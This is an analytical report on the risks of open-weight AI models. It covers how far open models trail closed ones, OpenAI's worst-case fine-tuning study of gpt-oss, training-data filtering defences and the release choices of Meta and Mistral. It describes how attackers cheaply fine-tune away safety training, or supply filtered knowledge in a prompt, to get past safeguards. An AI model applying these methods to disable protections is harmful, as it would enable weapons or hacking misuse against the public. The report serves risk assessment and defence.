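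Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, but the controls themselves were still a proposal on 3 December, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply, not that it is doing so. That seems right, and that possibility gives businesses a reason to keep copies of the models they depend on.

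### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of withholding a model depends on how soon someone else will publish an equally good one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its researchers combined many test results into one score for each model. For each day, they took the best open model and counted back to the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better.

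The method favors open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times using random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it won at least 5% of the comparisons. When the researchers instead required the open model to have a higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

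Epoch AI gives two more reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so those models don't appear in the comparison.

AISI measured hacking ability separately, giving models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at simulated networks such as The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

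| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability since 2023 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | About 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, internal tests of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

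By every estimate, the lag is a matter of months, but the trend is unclear. AISI found that the lag had narrowed, while Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose slightly. An average can also hide large jumps. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still far less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 then beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading models.

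### What a developer gains by withholding a model

A lag of four to seven months after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview would have ended between August and early November 2026. AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would match the sudden improvement that Mythos Preview brought. Kimi K3's results suggest that defenders got more time than the shortest estimates implied, but that time wasn't guaranteed. A developer shouldn't count on one model's privacy to keep a dangerous ability out of the world permanently.

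A delay of a few months can still help a lot if defenders use it to fix vulnerable computers, but without fixes it only postpones the harm. If defenders fixed half of the remaining vulnerable computers every two months, a quarter would still be exposed after four months and about 9% after seven.

Withholding a model may also make the lag longer. Some developers use distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one, and American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. Offering a model through an API keeps the weights private but still supplies the output. Limiting access to a small group of vetted users makes both the weights and the output harder to get. The effect on the lag depends on how much developers rely on distillation to catch up, which outsiders can't easily measure.

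People can now download a model that turns some published fixes into attacks, so the extra months help most when software makers can get a fix onto users' machines within days.

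## How developers test and protect open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to assess every model people could make from them, as well as the one it trained. A refusal rate, the usual evidence of safety, covers only the released version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this the key flaw in earlier tests of open-weight models, because a determined attacker may retrain the model before using it.

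Retraining a model to remove its safeguards can be cheap. A November 2024 critique in Transformer, *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, cites a study that put the cost of removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 at $200. People who can't retrain a model themselves can download a copy that someone else has altered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

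An attacker can also teach a model new skills. A developer therefore needs to know how much damage its model could do after someone removes its refusals and gives it some expert training.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

gpt-oss was the first language model whose weights OpenAI had published since GPT-2. OpenAI postponed it twice. In June 2025 Sam Altman moved the release to later in the summer, explaining that the researchers had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he put it off again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI published the model on 5 August in two sizes, so the second delay cost it about three weeks.

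For the safety study, OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They made a version that almost never refused requests, then trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI kept all of these versions private.

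OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. To answer them, Wallace and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of the model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. In biology, they also compared them with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

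| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the hostile training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the others | Worse on every test where the models scored above zero |
| Compared with open-weight rivals | Generally the best, though often by little | No comparison |

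SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further biology tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser.

The hostile training barely improved the model's hacking because the original model had never refused the hacking tests. Most of its failures came from giving up too early, wasting time on slow commands and misusing its tools. In OpenAI's simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching published code for flaws in private might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live network would probably be detected.

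OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, an already published model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang gave OpenAI feedback on the study. The limits that Wallace and colleagues acknowledge are substantial:

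- The training sets were fairly small, and the hacking set had no examples of real, previously unknown flaws.
- The altered models used simple tools. Other researchers have got better results by letting a model hand parts of a job to helper models.
- OpenAI had filtered some dangerous material out of the original training data, and the researchers didn't test what would happen if an attacker put it back.

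All three could make the altered model weaker than one a real attacker might build. Casper and colleagues add that, besides fine-tuning a model, an attacker can merge it with another model or delete some of its connections, and researchers have barely tested protections against those methods. The study therefore shows what one very good team managed in the time it had, and the true worst case is probably somewhat worse than what it found.

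### How much the answer owed to rival models

The finding on marginal risk depended on what other companies had already released. Without the models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, gpt-oss would have been far ahead of any other downloadable model, and OpenAI would have had to rely on the High threshold alone.

The comparison with rival models was unequal in a way that helps OpenAI's case. The researchers didn't give the rivals the same hostile training, so those models could probably do more than their scores suggest. If a rival already matches the altered gpt-oss without that training, it might do better than gpt-oss with it.

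One test supports OpenAI's conclusion less well. Models had to work out what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures that experts had used themselves and that weren't available online. Both the original gpt-oss and the altered version clearly beat all the open rivals. Because models can't have memorised the answers, this test is better evidence of ability than a public one. It is also the test on which gpt-oss improved most on the models people could already download.

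The finding about High may also have been a close call. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The altered gpt-oss was about as capable as o3, which OpenAI had released only three months before ChatGPT Agent.

One of the two findings has grown stronger, because rivals have since published much more capable models and attackers would lose almost nothing if every copy of gpt-oss disappeared today. But the finding about High gets weaker over time, because someone with better methods in 2027 can apply them to a file downloaded in 2025. By early 2026, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

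Neither finding applies to later models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the risks from successive releases can add up, and warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. The hacking results were out of date within a year, by which time open-weight models were getting far into AISI's simulated networks.

### Protection inside the weights

Users can delete any filter that comes with a downloaded model, so researchers have tried to make the weights themselves resist retraining. They often measure resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps the model withstands. In each step, the attacker runs the model on a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.

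Early defences did worse than their inventors claimed when other people tested them. Inventors often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps when a separate team attacked them, and many failed within dozens. Part of the gap may come from the different units, since 10,000 examples in batches of 32 make only 313 steps. The defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

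These defences try to hide or suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to stop the model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

A simple program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". The strictest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up about 8% of those in the main stage of training and included many harmless ones. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

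The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subjects but as well as before on unrelated ones. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as older defences.

Ten thousand steps may sound like a lot of work, but the computing is cheap. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives

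6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A modern AI chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish the attack in under nine hours, which would cost about $26 at $3 an hour. Casper and colleagues also estimate that such attacks cost tens of dollars. Any real protection must therefore come from the difficulty of collecting 300 million tokens of the right text, and they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. It would probably stop a casual user, but a state programme with its own biologists could collect the text.

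A more serious weakness of the filtered models was that they could use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt. A model that was not trained on virology can still use a virology paper, and many current systems search the web for papers themselves. An older defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text, helped against this. But no defence the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

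How well a model can search for knowledge it lacks matters a great deal. Human experts find better answers online than novices because they know what to look for and can recognise a bad source. If the same is true of models, removing the knowledge would still slow an attacker down. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

The evidence from beyond small language models is mixed. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut, and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than they would have expected without the cut. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because half of a very large amount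 of biology data still gives a model a lot to learn from.

Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* is more discouraging. In its tests of models built specifically for biology, harmful knowledge could persist despite the filtering, and the researchers could recover it with common techniques. The result may not apply to general-purpose language models like gpt-oss, but it shows that removing files from a training set doesn't guarantee that a model will lack the harmful ability.

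Larger models may also need stricter filtering because they can learn more from each example, but nobody yet knows how much stricter. The largest Llama and Muse models are far bigger than any that O'Brien and colleagues trained. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for instance, has 816 billion parameters, nearly 120 times as many as their largest model.

Filtering seems to work when a developer can remove most of a scientific field from the training data, but not for preventing rudeness or a willingness to help with crime. Filtering out hacking knowledge is especially awkward, because a model that knows nothing about breaking into computers would be little use for defending them.

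### Meta closes its best model and opens others

Meta was the best-known American publisher of open weights while it was developing Llama, but its safeguards were weak even by the standards of the time. Transformer notes that the main filter was an optional download, and that Meta's researchers found that Llama 3 complied with malicious requests up to 26% of the time. The researchers expected whoever deployed the model to add protections, which criminals were unlikely to do.

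On 8 April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark and kept its weights private, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a clean break with Llama. Meta replaced its safety framework with the stricter Advanced AI Scaling Framework the same day, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risks acceptable for the model's "deployment within Meta AI", where the company controls access.

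By July Meta had a version that reached its "high risk" threshold before safeguards. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), several layers of protection reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", so the company released the model.

In August, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that has 30 billion parameters and can run on a good home computer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the page that accompanies the weights, places the model outside the framework's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway and rated it "moderate or lower" for all three dangers. The rating for chemistry and biology came from tests on Glimmer itself, but Meta inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control from those of the first Muse Spark, a stronger model.

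That inference is reasonable, since a weaker model is unlikely to be better at hacking. Glimmer also scored below Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone could already download, on all six chemistry and biology tests, though on one the gap was only 1.7 points. But the page reports no test of a deliberately altered Glimmer. A small model also takes less computing power to retrain than Kimi K3, which matters if an attacker has only one computer.

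Muse Spark Open, which Meta published on 15 October, is a harder case because filters on Meta's servers can't protect a copy on someone else's machine. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) ("Meta makes 'Muse Spark' available for download and local use") reports that the model is based on Muse Spark 1.2. If version 1.2 is at least as capable as 1.1, it probably also reaches "high risk" before safeguards.

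Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify it, and that the model passed release criteria based on the company's framework. But safety training is the protection that fine-tuning removes most easily, and neither Mint nor Arab 48 mentions a test like OpenAI's. The criteria may still be sound, and the added risk may be small, since Kimi K3 beat Muse Spark Open by 85 to 76.4 on a programming test in Meta's own comparison. Even so, Meta would make a much better case by publishing a test like OpenAI's.

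Meta still keeps its strongest model, Muse Wonder, on its own servers. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

### Mistral's preview and the Chinese developers

The French company Mistral tried a short staged release. On 6 October 2026 it offered a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, through its API and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It published them on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

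For 23 days, Mistral could watch how people used the model and could still shut it off, which is better than publishing the weights on the first day. But Mistral had already promised to release them by a fixed date, so it would have had to break that promise to act on a bad result. Three weeks of ordinary use also shows little about what people will do once they can retrain the model.

A developer could learn more from a preview by letting customers fine-tune the model through the API. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer doing this as a step towards releasing the weights would usually not want to restrict the data customers train on, because it would want to see realistic misuse. Some attackers would get an altered model a few weeks early, but the developer could still close their accounts and cancel the release.

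Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adapted the safeguards accordingly. It reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it measured for an open model. The figure is Mistral's own and applies only to the model as released. An attacker who is refused can also try again.

Chinese developers published some safety results in 2025. In its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with GPT-4o, and warned that fine-tuning could weaken it. Moonshot tested how well Kimi K2 resisted prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, and Zhipu gave GLM-4.5 a multiple-choice safety test. These results are useful to a company choosing a model for its customers, but much less useful for predicting what an attacker could make from the weights.

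American and European developers mostly had the same gap. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Their survey mainly covers models from 2025, so it doesn't establish how Moonshot, Zhipu or Xiaomi tested their 2026 models. AISI's later tests suggest that refusals, at least, were not a priority for some of these developers.

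### Which limits still work after copying?

Developers use several other methods to limit an open release. They differ most in what they can do once somebody has the file.

| Limit | Before anyone has the file | After someone has copied it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Sets terms for everyone | Deters companies that the developer could sue, but not criminals |
| API preview | Lets the developer watch for misuse and cancel the release | Does nothing, though defenders have had some warning |
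| Publishing only a weaker model | Keeps the strongest abilities on the developer's servers | Limits what the copy can do until someone improves it |
| Filtering the training data | Keeps some knowledge out of the model | Makes that knowledge harder to train in, but not to supply in a prompt |
| Keeping part of the model on a server | Lets the developer refuse requests | Makes the copy useless unless someone rebuilds the missing part |

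Licences mostly protect the developer's income. Under Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open, a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Mistral also requires a commercial licence from anyone offering Large 4 as a service. DeepSeek's licences have no such limit.

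A rule about hosting could improve safety if the developer only permitted hosts that agreed to watch for abuse, but it wouldn't affect people who run the model privately. In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used Llama. Meta replied that its policy didn't authorise this, but the policy hadn't prevented it. Researchers are developing ways to tell which model another was built from. These could help a developer prove that a company broke the developer's licence, but the developer would still have to find the culprit and persuade a court to act.

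Keeping part of the model on a server gives the developer more control but makes the model slower, because the user's computer has to contact the server repeatedly while the model writes. In tests on small models, attackers could easily reconstruct a small missing part, and nobody knows how well this approach would protect a large model. A developer could also encrypt the whole model so that it works only with the developer's help. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but gpt-oss-120b has thousands of times more. Neither method gives users a complete model they can run on their own, so both are better suited to a trial period before an open release.

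Publishing only weaker models is the most dependable of these limits, because people can't easily get a model to do something it isn't capable of. But a hospital that needs to keep its records private then gets a worse model than a hospital that can use the developer's servers. The protection fades as people improve the model with further training and better tools, and it covers only one company's models.
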